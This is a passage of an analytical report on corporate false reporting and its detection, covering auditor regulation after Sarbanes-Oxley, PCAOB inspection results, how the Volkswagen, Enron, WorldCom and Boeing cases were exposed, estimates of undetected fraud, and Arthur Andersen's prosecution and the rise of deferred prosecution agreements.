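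The results also may not carry over fully to company accounts. An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney's smoke again, but nobody can check the value of a ten-year gas contract by measurement. Gujarat's auditors, unlike Andersen, were small businesses with little public reputation to protect. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that professional standards alone will keep auditors honest when their clients choose and pay them and nobody checks their work.

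### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed for auditors

Congress dealt with several of Andersen's conflicts one by one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

| Weakness before 2002 | What the Act changed |
|---|---|
| Auditors sold consulting and internal auditing to the companies they audited | Banned internal auditing, systems design, valuation and several other services for audit clients; the audit committee must approve the rest, including tax work |
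| Managers could press for the removal of a critical auditor | Made an audit committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor |
| Auditors took senior finance jobs with their clients | Barred a firm from auditing a company for a year after a member of the audit team takes a top finance job there |
| The same partner could run an audit indefinitely | Required the lead partner to change after five years |
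| Managers withheld records from auditors | Made it illegal for a company's officers and directors to mislead its auditor |
| The profession largely policed itself | Created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms |
| The company paid its auditor | No change |

Some of these rules would have made little difference at Enron. Duncan had run the account only since 1997, so the rotation rule would have let him stay until after the company collapsed. Enron's audit committee was already responsible for ensuring Andersen's independence, and none of its members had ever telephoned the firm. The ban on consulting would have helped more, since it removed much of the extra money an auditor could earn by pleasing managers.

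Congress adopted a form of the back-checking used in the Gujarat experiment but left the company to choose and pay its auditor, much as Boeing still pays the employees who represent the FAA. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 public company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They do not audit the company again, so neither a clean inspection nor a bad one shows whether the accounts were right.

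### The latest inspection results

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published its reports on the 2025 inspections of the six largest audit firms. The table gives the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
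|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| **These four combined** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Ernst & Young attributed its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculated that the earlier trend pointed to a deficiency rate of 14% to 17% for the four largest firms, and put the odds that chance alone explained their improvement since 2024 at 1 in 14,000. It suggested that the PCAOB's board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The four reports were dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, and firms may challenge a draft before publication. The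 article described this explanation as speculation about a confidential process.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the statistics give it little support. Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they look risky, so a change in how they choose could move the rate even if neither the audits nor the regulator's strictness changed. The rate for the four firms was also low in 2020 (12%) and 2021 (16%), according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 2025 looks less unusual than it does when compared only with 2022 and 2023.

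Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). In October 2026 the PCAOB's staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026). Regulators in other countries reported a slight rise in findings but warned that such changes need not reflect lasting changes in audit quality, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*.

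The PCAOB is weaker than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reported that the PCAOB's budget was cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%. It also brought fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units, including one for the global audit networks.

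In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Investors would then depend more on the PCAOB's own inspectors to find weaknesses in how a firm supervises its audits. Investors often wouldn't learn what the inspectors found, because the law keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months (PCAOB 2026, report on KPMG).

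## How the false reports were found, and how many are not

The EPA, the FAA, the SEC and Arthur Andersen were supposed to check these companies' reports, but none was the first to notice that the reports were false. University researchers measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road, and Boeing's omissions came out because two aircraft crashed. Journalists and investors questioned Enron's profits, and WorldCom's internal auditors searched its ledger.

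### A study meant to show that diesels could be clean

Tests in Europe prompted the West Virginia University study. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had driven diesel cars on set routes and found NOx emissions averaging four to seven times the European limits. According to a timeline by Carder and colleagues, the ICCT then wanted to test diesels sold in America, where the limits were stricter, to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The ICCT did not suspect anyone of cheating.

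The university proposed a budget of $193,662 with several options, and the ICCT awarded it $69,387. Carder had to find another $20,000 to $30,000 elsewhere, according to The New York Times' *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success* (2016). The team had planned to drive in West Virginia and northern Florida, but moved to southern California because it had trouble finding suitable cars. The move was lucky, because CARB had a certification laboratory there and tested two of the cars on its rollers.

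The three vehicles were a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, a Volkswagen Passat with urea injection, and a BMW X5, also with urea injection. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) calls them Vehicles A, B and C. The team scanned each vehicle for fault codes before testing and found none.

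A portable instrument in each car measured the car's exhaust as it drove. The instruments' batteries lasted only for short trips, so the team bolted petrol generators from hardware shops to the backs of the cars. With the equipment and two people on board, the Volkswagens weighed about 10% more than in the official test. This might have raised their emissions a little, but the BMW carried more extra weight than they did.

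### What the cars emitted

The limit for all three vehicles was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or 0.043 grams per kilometre. Thompson and colleagues reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, or about 0.65 to 1.5 grams per kilometre, and that the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, or about 0.2 to 0.9 grams per kilometre. The table gives the average for each route, with the multiple of the limit in brackets.

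| Route | Jetta (g/km) | Passat (g/km) | BMW X5 (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles highway, 70 km | 0.61 (14) | 0.34 (8) | 0.05 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles city streets, 26 km | 0.99 (23) | 0.81 (19) | 0.07 (1.6) |
| Mountain road, 59 km | 1.51 (35) | 0.67 (16) | 0.41 (10) |
| San Diego city streets, 21 km | 1.48 (34) | 0.68 (16) | Not tested |
| San Francisco city streets, 27 km | Not tested | 0.82 (19) | 0.05 (1.2) |
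| **CARB laboratory, US urban cycle** | **0.022 (0.5)** | **0.016 (0.4)** | **Not tested** |

The most revealing route was in Los Angeles, on almost the same streets that engineers had used to develop the official urban cycle. NOx emissions on those streets were 45 times as high for the Jetta, and about 50 times as high for the Passat, as in the laboratory test that simulated them. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally raises NOx, while the road tests began with a warm engine. That difference should have made the road results lower.

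The team also drove the Passat about 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

The BMW's average emissions were above the laboratory limit on every route, though the excess was small except on the mountain road, and no rule required cars to meet that limit on the road. Carder was slightly too generous in saying that the car had performed "very nicely", at or below its certification levels (The Hans India, 2015). But the BMW did show that a diesel could run fairly cleanly in ordinary driving, as the ICCT had hoped to prove.

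The researchers at first doubted their results. John German of the ICCT told the University of Michigan that he had thought the cars were malfunctioning. The contractors suspected their equipment and kept recalibrating it. They had also run the portable instrument alongside CARB's laboratory equipment on the Passat to check its accuracy.

Thompson and colleagues suggested several reasons why the Passat did so much worse than the BMW, including a catalyst that was too small and a control strategy that saved urea so that drivers could refill less often. The second was close to what Audi had done in its larger engine. But they did not suggest that the software recognised the test. They took the good laboratory results as further evidence that the Volkswagens were "operating as intended", and warned that their conclusions applied only to the three vehicles tested. After the scandal broke, Carder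 told the German broadcaster DW that the data made it easy to see that the emission controls had not been active when they needed to be, but the reason was harder to see.

The team presented its results in San Diego in March 2014 without naming the cars, although the technical details pointed to Volkswagen. Most of the American audience seemed to miss the significance, according to a European researcher quoted in *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*, but CARB officials who were there recognized it. The New York Times reported that CARB tested more Volkswagen diesels and found that they emitted less pollution with a cold engine than with a warm one, the reverse of the normal pattern. A car would behave this way if it started each trip in test mode and then left it.

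The university could publish an odd result, but only the regulators could make Volkswagen explain it, and that took another eighteen months. German noted that Volkswagen could have secretly removed the defeat device during its recall, although the cars would still have exceeded the limit.

### How the other failures came out

Enron's published accounts gave outsiders some reasons for suspicion. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil reported in the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal that Enron and other energy traders depended heavily on profits they had estimated but not yet received. The article prompted James Chanos, a short seller, to study Enron's filings, and that November he began betting that its share price would fall. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in Fortune how the company made its money.

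In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, to warn him about the company's accounting. Lay gave the matter to Enron's usual law firm, which saw no need for a wider investigation. Her letter became public only in January 2002, after the bankruptcy. By then The Wall Street Journal had reported on Fastow's partnerships, and Enron had acknowledged an SEC inquiry into them on 22 October 2001.

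At WorldCom, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team began examining the company's capital spending in spring 2002. One of her staff found a way to search the ledger that WorldCom had refused to show Andersen, and the team discovered large entries with no supporting documents. Sullivan, who had ordered the entries, asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went instead to the head of the board's audit committee, and WorldCom announced the false entries on 25 June.

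The Lion Air crash in October 2018 revealed MCAS. The flight recorder had captured the system's repeated commands, and Boeing told airlines about it the next month. Even after this disclosure, the 737 MAX stayed in service until the second crash.

| False or incomplete report | How long it stood | Who exposed it | What they could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's 2.0-litre diesels | From the 2009 models to September 2015: more than six years | University researchers, then CARB | The cars' exhaust on the road |
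| Audi's assurance about its 3.0-litre diesels | March to November 2015: eight months | The EPA and CARB | The cars, in tests beyond the standard cycles |
| Enron's accounts for 1997 onwards | To November 2001: nearly four years | Journalists and short sellers raised doubts; Enron's staff found the Chewco papers | Published accounts; then the company's files |
| WorldCom's line costs | From 1999 to June 2002: about three years | Internal auditors | The general ledger |
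| Boeing's description of MCAS to the FAA's training group | From March 2016 to late 2018: more than two and a half years | Crash investigators | Flight recorders and wreckage |

In most of these cases, someone who had not helped produce the report could examine what it described. The researchers could rent a Jetta without Volkswagen's permission, and the crash investigators had the flight recorder. Cooper is a partial exception because she worked for WorldCom and reported to Sullivan on most matters. But her team had not made the false entries, and she could take its findings to the board.

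Enron is the main exception. Weil and Chanos became suspicious from the published accounts alone, but nobody could establish what was wrong with Chewco until someone found the papers about its cash deposit.

The Audi case suggests that detection can be much faster when a regulator looks in the right place. The EPA formally accused the company less than six weeks after warning carmakers that it might run additional tests. By then, regulators knew what to look for because of Volkswagen's earlier admission.

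### Who usually exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first set off the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Watkins.

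The companies themselves revealed about 30% of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Among the other 152 cases:

- employees exposed 17%
- short sellers and analysts exposed about 14% each
- journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each
- auditors exposed 10%
- the SEC exposed 7%

Journalists accounted for 24% when the researchers weighted cases by the size of their settlements and fines, probably because bigger scandals make better stories.

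Employees and auditors had the best access to inside information, but often suffered for using it. Of the employees who came forward by name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. In most cases the client ended the relationship.

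Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. A person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters particularly in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers had any effect. The share of frauds exposed by auditors did rise after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, from 6% to 24%.

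These percentages probably understate the role of employees, since an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist or short seller. They also describe only the frauds that somebody exposed.

### Using Andersen's collapse to estimate undetected fraud

Andersen's collapse offered a way to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to search the old accounts for problems. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors were also suspicious. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared the frauds found at these companies with those found at companies that had used other auditors.

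Suppose that 12% of companies in both groups are committing fraud. If the extra scrutiny exposes every fraud among former Andersen clients, 12% of them will be caught. If only 4% of the other companies are caught, ordinary scrutiny must be finding one fraud in three. In general:

*detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught*

The method assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny afterwards exposed all the fraud among Andersen's former clients.

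The sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They used four measures of misconduct. The number of cases in each group can be calculated from their published totals and ratios.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated detection rate |
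|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| All securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The preferred estimate combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to find those problems. It gives a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were allegedly committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 33% suggests that about 10% were committing such fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7% to 14%.

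### How far to trust the estimate

The most serious doubt is whether Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. If Andersen tolerated more fraud than other auditors, that would partly explain the larger number of cases among its former clients, and ordinary scrutiny would be catching more than a third of frauds.

Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. But four of these measures counted only detected misconduct, and would miss any that Andersen had let pass. The other four were based on statistical warning signs in the accounts. They are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone having caught the company, though they identify fraud only roughly.

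They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006 and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. This makes it less likely that Andersen's clients were in unusually dishonest businesses. The result does not show that Andersen had been as strict as its rivals, because by then all its former clients had new auditors.

The estimate based on auditors' discoveries is also fragile. If there had been five cases among former Andersen clients instead of seven, the detection rate would have been 41% instead of 29%. Excluding communications and transport companies, which were common among Andersen's clients, raises the estimate to 59% and makes the difference between the groups statistically insignificant. The estimate based on restatements, by contrast, stayed between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region the researchers excluded.

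But restatements make up 168 of the 189 cases behind the preferred estimate, and a restatement may correct an honest mistake. A new auditor also has a reason to insist on corrections in doubtful cases, since the previous auditor will take the blame. The one-third figure is therefore better supported for inaccurate accounts than for deliberate fraud. Even the class actions in the study were allegations that companies settled, usually without admitting wrongdoing.

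The second assumption is probably false too, but that error biases the estimate in the opposite direction. About a quarter of Andersen's former clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm and might not have wanted to expose old mistakes. Enron's collapse probably also led to closer scrutiny of companies that had never used Andersen. Both would make ordinary detection look more effective than it was, which is why Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of total fraud as a lower bound. The estimate is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies.

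The researchers reached the 10% figure partly by applying the 33% detection rate to all securities fraud, although their own estimate for that category was 47%. Using 47% would reduce the total to about 7%. They argue that the true rate must be below 47% because new auditors were unlikely to uncover frauds outside the accounts, such as the auction house Sotheby's hiding its price-fixing from investors. That is plausible, but it does not show that the rate is 33%.

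Earlier versions of the paper gave higher totals. The 2014 version of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The 2021 version put the total at 11%. Other methods produce a much wider range. In one survey, 169 finance chiefs estimated that about 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. Zakolyukina's statistical model implied that 73% of chief executives manipulated their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation came to light. These studies defined misconduct differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

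The evidence shows that regulators and auditors miss more than a small share of false accounts, but it can't establish that share precisely. It is also old, and Dyck and colleagues did not test whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced fraud. Their estimate that fraud cost American shareholders $830 billion in 2021 therefore assumes that companies were still cheating as often as they did around the time of Enron.

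## Arthur Andersen's prosecution and the rise of deferred prosecution agreements

In June 2002, a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The firm stopped auditing public companies at the end of August, and those clients all needed new auditors. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Many lawyers and officials concluded that a criminal charge could destroy a large company, and US prosecutors came to rely much more on agreements that spare companies a conviction.

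### The destruction of the Enron documents

Andersen expected an investigation before the shredding began. On 9 October 2001 Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer, noted that "some SEC investigation" was "highly probable", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The next day Michael Odom, a partner who supervised David Duncan, urged 89 employees at a training session, including ten from Duncan's Enron team, to follow the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. He said that if they destroyed something under the policy and somebody sued the next day, "that's great", because it would be "gone and irretrievable".

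The reminders continued as the SEC closed in:

- **12 October:** Temple suggested that Odom remind the Enron team of the policy.
- **19 October:** Enron sent Andersen a copy of a letter in which the SEC asked Enron for information.
- **20 October:** Temple told Andersen's Enron crisis team to make sure to follow the policy.
- **23 October:** Duncan told his team to comply with it, and staff began destroying large numbers of paper and electronic documents.
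- **26 October:** Another partner saw Duncan shredding and told him this "wouldn't be the best time in the world" for it.
- **8 November:** The SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.
- **9 November:** Duncan's secretary emailed staff: "No more shredding".

None of these reminders told anyone to destroy evidence, just as Volkswagen's lawyer later told engineers only to "check" their documents. But Andersen's policy also told staff to destroy nothing related to threatened litigation, and a connected policy covered government investigations the firm judged likely. If Temple wanted the team to follow the rules faithfully, she should have told them to stop destroying Enron documents.

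Andersen reported the destruction of documents to the SEC and the Department of Justice on 4 January 2002. It dismissed Duncan and blamed the Houston office, but according to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), partners in Chicago and London had also begun deleting files and shredding records after an email from the firm's legal department.

Morrison (2004), who began her career at Andersen and is married to a retired partner of the firm, defended it in *Rush to judgment*. She argued that staff had destroyed only things like duplicate copies of old memos, old magazines and requests for charitable donations, and had done so before any subpoena arrived. She is right about the subpoena, but Andersen had known about the SEC's inquiry since 19 October. Nobody can now check everything that was shredded. According to the government's brief, on 31 October Duncan began to destroy a document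 marked "smoking gun" in front of one of Andersen's own investigators and said "we don't need this".

### A charge of obstruction

A grand jury indicted Andersen in March 2002 on one count of obstructing justice. The law made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade others to withhold documents from an official proceeding, or to alter them for use in one. The charge covered one month, from 10 October to 9 November 2001. The trial jury therefore did not have to decide whether Andersen had knowingly approved false accounts. Proving that would have been much harder, because prosecutors would have had to show what the auditors believed about years of complicated transactions.

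Brickey thought Andersen's record helped explain why prosecutors charged the whole firm. Andersen was already under a court order not to violate securities laws, as part of its Waste Management settlement. It had promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended in that case, and the same partner had devised the document policy. Under federal law, a firm is liable for crimes its employees commit in their work and on its behalf, even if senior managers did not approve them. According to one press account, Andersen proposed turning the Houston office into a separate company that prosecutors could charge on its own, but the government insisted that the whole firm take responsibility.

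The trial lasted six weeks. The jurors deliberated for seven days and said they were deadlocked. The judge urged them to keep trying, and three days later they found Andersen guilty.

### Why the Supreme Court overturned the conviction

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the judge had given the jury the wrong instructions. Persuading someone to withhold documents is often lawful. A lawyer may advise a client to keep privileged papers from the government, and a manager may normally tell staff to follow a valid document policy, even if the policy is partly meant to keep information from outsiders.

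The words "knowingly" and "corruptly" separate the crime from this ordinary behaviour. The government argued that "knowingly" did not apply to "corruptly persuades", but the Court held that it did. The Court associated "knowingly" with awareness and "corruptly" with wrongful or immoral conduct, so a person commits the crime only if they are conscious of doing wrong.

The Court found three faults in what the judge had told the jury:

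- **Honest belief:** jurors could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful".
- **Dishonesty:** the standard instruction required a dishonest intent to "subvert or undermine" a proceeding. At the prosecutors' request, the judge dropped the word "dishonestly" and added "impede". Anyone who innocently persuades a colleague to withhold a document impedes an investigation in some sense.
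- **A particular proceeding:** the instructions led jurors to believe that they need not connect the shredding to any particular proceeding. The Court agreed that a proceeding need not have begun, but said the persuader must have one in mind.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without addressing whether Andersen was innocent, and a jury with correct instructions could still have convicted the firm. There was good evidence that Temple had a particular proceeding in mind, since on 12 October she had recorded the Enron matter in her computer as a government or regulatory investigation. It is less clear that she or Duncan knew they were doing wrong. Duncan pleaded guilty to witness tampering, but before the Court had explained what the crime required. The first jury nearly failed to reach a verdict even with instructions that favoured the prosecution, so a second trial could easily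 have ended in acquittal.

### How the agreements work

In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges but suspend them, then drop them if the company meets set terms. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they agree not to file charges at all. In either case, the company usually admits to a statement of facts and promises to improve its compliance over one to three years. If it breaks its promises, prosecutors can prosecute it using the facts it admitted.

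Courts have little say in non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) or deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). The Manhattan Institute's *Justice Out of the Shadows* notes that judges never review NPAs. For a DPA, the Department of Justice maintains that a judge may check only whether the delay in prosecution complies with speedy-trial law.

Andersen had already benefited from a DPA before the Enron scandal. In 1996 it paid $10.3 million to settle federal fraud charges over its work for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company. According to Brickey, the prosecutor agreed to a DPA partly to avoid harming innocent employees and because there was no evidence of firm-wide wrongdoing. Andersen did not have to admit anything. It had begun destroying "extraneous" Colonial documents after the client's troubles came to light.

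### How common the agreements became

The campaign group Public Citizen opposes DPAs and NPAs, which it calls "leniency agreements". Its *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low* counts them alongside successful prosecutions of companies and groups the figures by presidential term, using federal fiscal years, which begin in October.

| Fiscal years | Successful prosecutions | DPAs and NPAs | Total |
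|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 1,001 | 6 | 1,007 |
| 2001–2004 | 820 | 14 | 834 |
| 2005–2008 | 800 | 102 | 902 |
| 2009–2012 | 673 | 133 | 806 |
| 2013–2016 | 647 | 182 | 829 |
| 2017–2020 | 442 | 137 | 579 |
| 2021–2024 | 382 | 74 | 456 |

Prosecutors made 168 more agreements in 2013–2016 than in 2001–2004, and brought 173 fewer successful prosecutions. This fits the complaint that agreements replaced convictions, but the totals do not show whether both involved the same kinds of company.

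The number of agreements then fell sharply. Public Citizen's *Enforcement Abyss* gives 45 for 2020 and 32 for 2021, and the group's later reports imply 11 for 2022, 14 for 2023 and 17 for 2024. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in these cases, counts by calendar year. Its *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* gives 22 for 2024, and its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) gives 14 for 2025 (eight DPAs and six NPAs). Another law firm's report, Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, gives only eight for 2025. Counts vary by source, but prosecutors clearly make far fewer of these agreements than they did ten years ago.

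Successful prosecutions of companies have fallen too, so prosecutors have not made up for this with more convictions. They also do not often charge a large company without a deal. In 2025 the Department of Justice's Fraud Section indicted three companies, which it had not done in 15 years, according to the lawyer Sean Tonolli.

The surge after 2004 is consistent with the idea that Andersen's collapse frightened prosecutors, but it could have other causes. *Structural Reform Prosecution* (Garrett, 2007) divides its list of agreements into those before and after a Department of Justice memo of January 2003. Prosecutors had also been willing to consider a DPA for Andersen itself, before they knew how its case would end.

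### Did the prosecution kill Andersen?

The case against charging large companies is that an indictment drives away customers, and a conviction may bar the company from its business. The company then fails, and thousands of people who did nothing wrong lose their jobs. Andersen's lawyers argued this in March 2002, comparing an indictment to a death sentence before trial. The SEC's rules supported part of their argument, because a felony conviction would disqualify Andersen from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, which it had not promised to do.

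But Andersen was already in serious trouble. It had disclosed the shredding in January, and in February it hired Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to propose reforms. It also looked for a merger. According to press reports cited by Brickey, Deloitte and Ernst & Young had ended talks by 14 March, the day the indictment became public, because they feared taking on Andersen's liabilities. Brickey writes that an indictment could "further erode" Andersen's client base, which implies that some clients had already left.

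The indictment probably made Andersen's client losses much worse. Waste Management left later in March, as other clients were leaving. This was almost three months before the verdict, so the conviction cannot have caused these departures. Without a charge, Andersen might have survived as a smaller firm, but it would still have faced investor lawsuits and an SEC case. Volcker's rescue plan also depended on partners agreeing to stay at a less profitable firm.

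Andersen also had some chance of avoiding a trial. It proposed a DPA under which it would reform its management, accept a monitor and discipline those responsible for the shredding. The government wanted the firm to admit wrongdoing and accept a three-year term, but Andersen wanted a shorter term and would admit only that some employees had done wrong. Its lawyer later said it would have accepted "in a New York second" a deal like the one the investment bank Merrill Lynch reached over its own dealings with Enron. But that deal required Merrill Lynch to accept responsibility for its employees' acts, which Andersen had refused to do. Andersen's refusal was understandable, because state regulators might have revoked its licences if it had admitted guilt.

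Andersen's US workforce fell from 28,000 partners and employees to fewer than 3,000 by the end of August 2002. Employees were harmed, but the drop overstates how much, because Andersen's former clients still needed audits. Some partners took their clients with them to other firms, and many less senior employees probably moved as well.

### Do convicted companies fail?

Andersen is only one case. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, looked at what happened to publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from a draft of his paper:

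| What happened to the company | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange | 36 |
| Merged or was bought on favourable terms | 11 |
| Failed for reasons unrelated to the conviction | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |
| **Total** | **51** |

These results are strong evidence that convictions don't usually destroy companies, but weaker evidence that they almost never do. If one conviction in twenty destroyed the company, a sample of 51 would still contain no such cases about 7% of the time.

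The sample is also likely to contain the companies best able to survive. Prosecutors who worried about destroying a company could offer it a DPA, which would keep it out of Markoff's study. A company that expected a guilty plea to ruin it also had a strong reason to hold out for a DPA. Markoff can therefore show that the convicted companies survived, but those that received DPAs might have done worse if convicted.

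Markoff partly allows for this by recommending that DPAs be kept for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten. Andersen is an obvious example because it sold assurance that other companies' accounts were reliable, whereas a convicted carmaker can still sell cars. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* reports that Samuel Buell, who helped prosecute Andersen, also thinks the large audit firms were exceptionally vulnerable because their business depended on a reputation for honesty.

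Some other companies depend on government contracts or licences that they could lose after a conviction. *Does Conviction Matter?* argues that a DPA leaves many agencies free to decide whether excluding a company would serve their interests. This is a good reason to use DPAs where exclusion would otherwise be automatic, but it does not justify them for companies that do not depend on the government.

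### Do large companies buy their way out?

Critics say agreements let big companies pay to avoid convictions that small ones must accept. In 2023, 10 of the 14 companies that received agreements had at least 5,000 employees, while about 76% of the companies prosecuted had 50 or fewer, according to Common Dreams (2024). Part of this difference may be justified, because the person who committed the crime at a very small company is often the owner, which leaves fewer innocent people to protect.

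The largest recent cases do not fit the complaint well. Gibson Dunn found that all eight settlements worth at least $1 billion from 2022 to 2025 included guilty pleas. Between 2009 and 2020, prosecutors made six DPAs and NPAs with criminal penalties of that size, two of which came with guilty pleas by subsidiaries or affiliates.

Critics also say the agreements do not deter crime. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* identified 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after receiving an agreement, and 24 of them then received at least one more agreement. Andersen's DPA over Colonial Realty is an early example of an agreement that failed to change a company's behaviour. But these figures do not show that convictions work better, because a company with 100,000 employees is likely to have some who break the law, however its first case was resolved.

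The main argument for the agreements is that they secure cooperation and reform. A company holds most of the evidence about its own crimes, and an agreement gives it a reason to hand that evidence over, which should help prosecutors convict the people responsible. But prosecutors charged individuals in only 134 of 497 cases with agreements from 2001 to 2018, or 27%, according to *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019).

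Prosecutors can also require an independent monitor to check that a company keeps its promises. They can impose such conditions without a DPA, and Markoff found that many plea agreements required compliance programmes too. Agreements have become less demanding. Gibson Dunn found that 73% of the agreements and public decisions not to prosecute in 2020 required either a monitor or regular reports from the company, compared with 39% in 2025.

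In May 2025 the Department of Justice told its Criminal Division to impose compliance monitors only when necessary. Neither the division nor the regional US Attorneys' Offices imposed a new one that year, although prosecutors required independent consultants in at least two cases, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Criminal Enforcement in the Trump II Administration* (2026). Companies far more often reported on their own progress. If prosecutors allow this for a company caught making false reports, they will be relying on that company's own reports to tell whether it has stopped.

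## The penalties on Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, about eighteen months after the EPA publicly accused it. Boeing avoided a conviction for deceiving the FAA about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, by signing a deferred prosecution agreement and later a non-prosecution agreement.

### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen admitted three felonies, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat* (2017):

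- conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act
- obstructing justice by destroying documents
- importing cars by means of false statements

The import charge arose from another set of self-reports. Volkswagen had told US customs that each of nearly 590,000 cars complied with environmental law. The U.S. Department of Justice gives these sums:

| Sanction | Amount |
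|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion |
| Civil penalties over emissions and customs | $1.45 billion |
| Civil penalty over the financing of the cars | $50 million |
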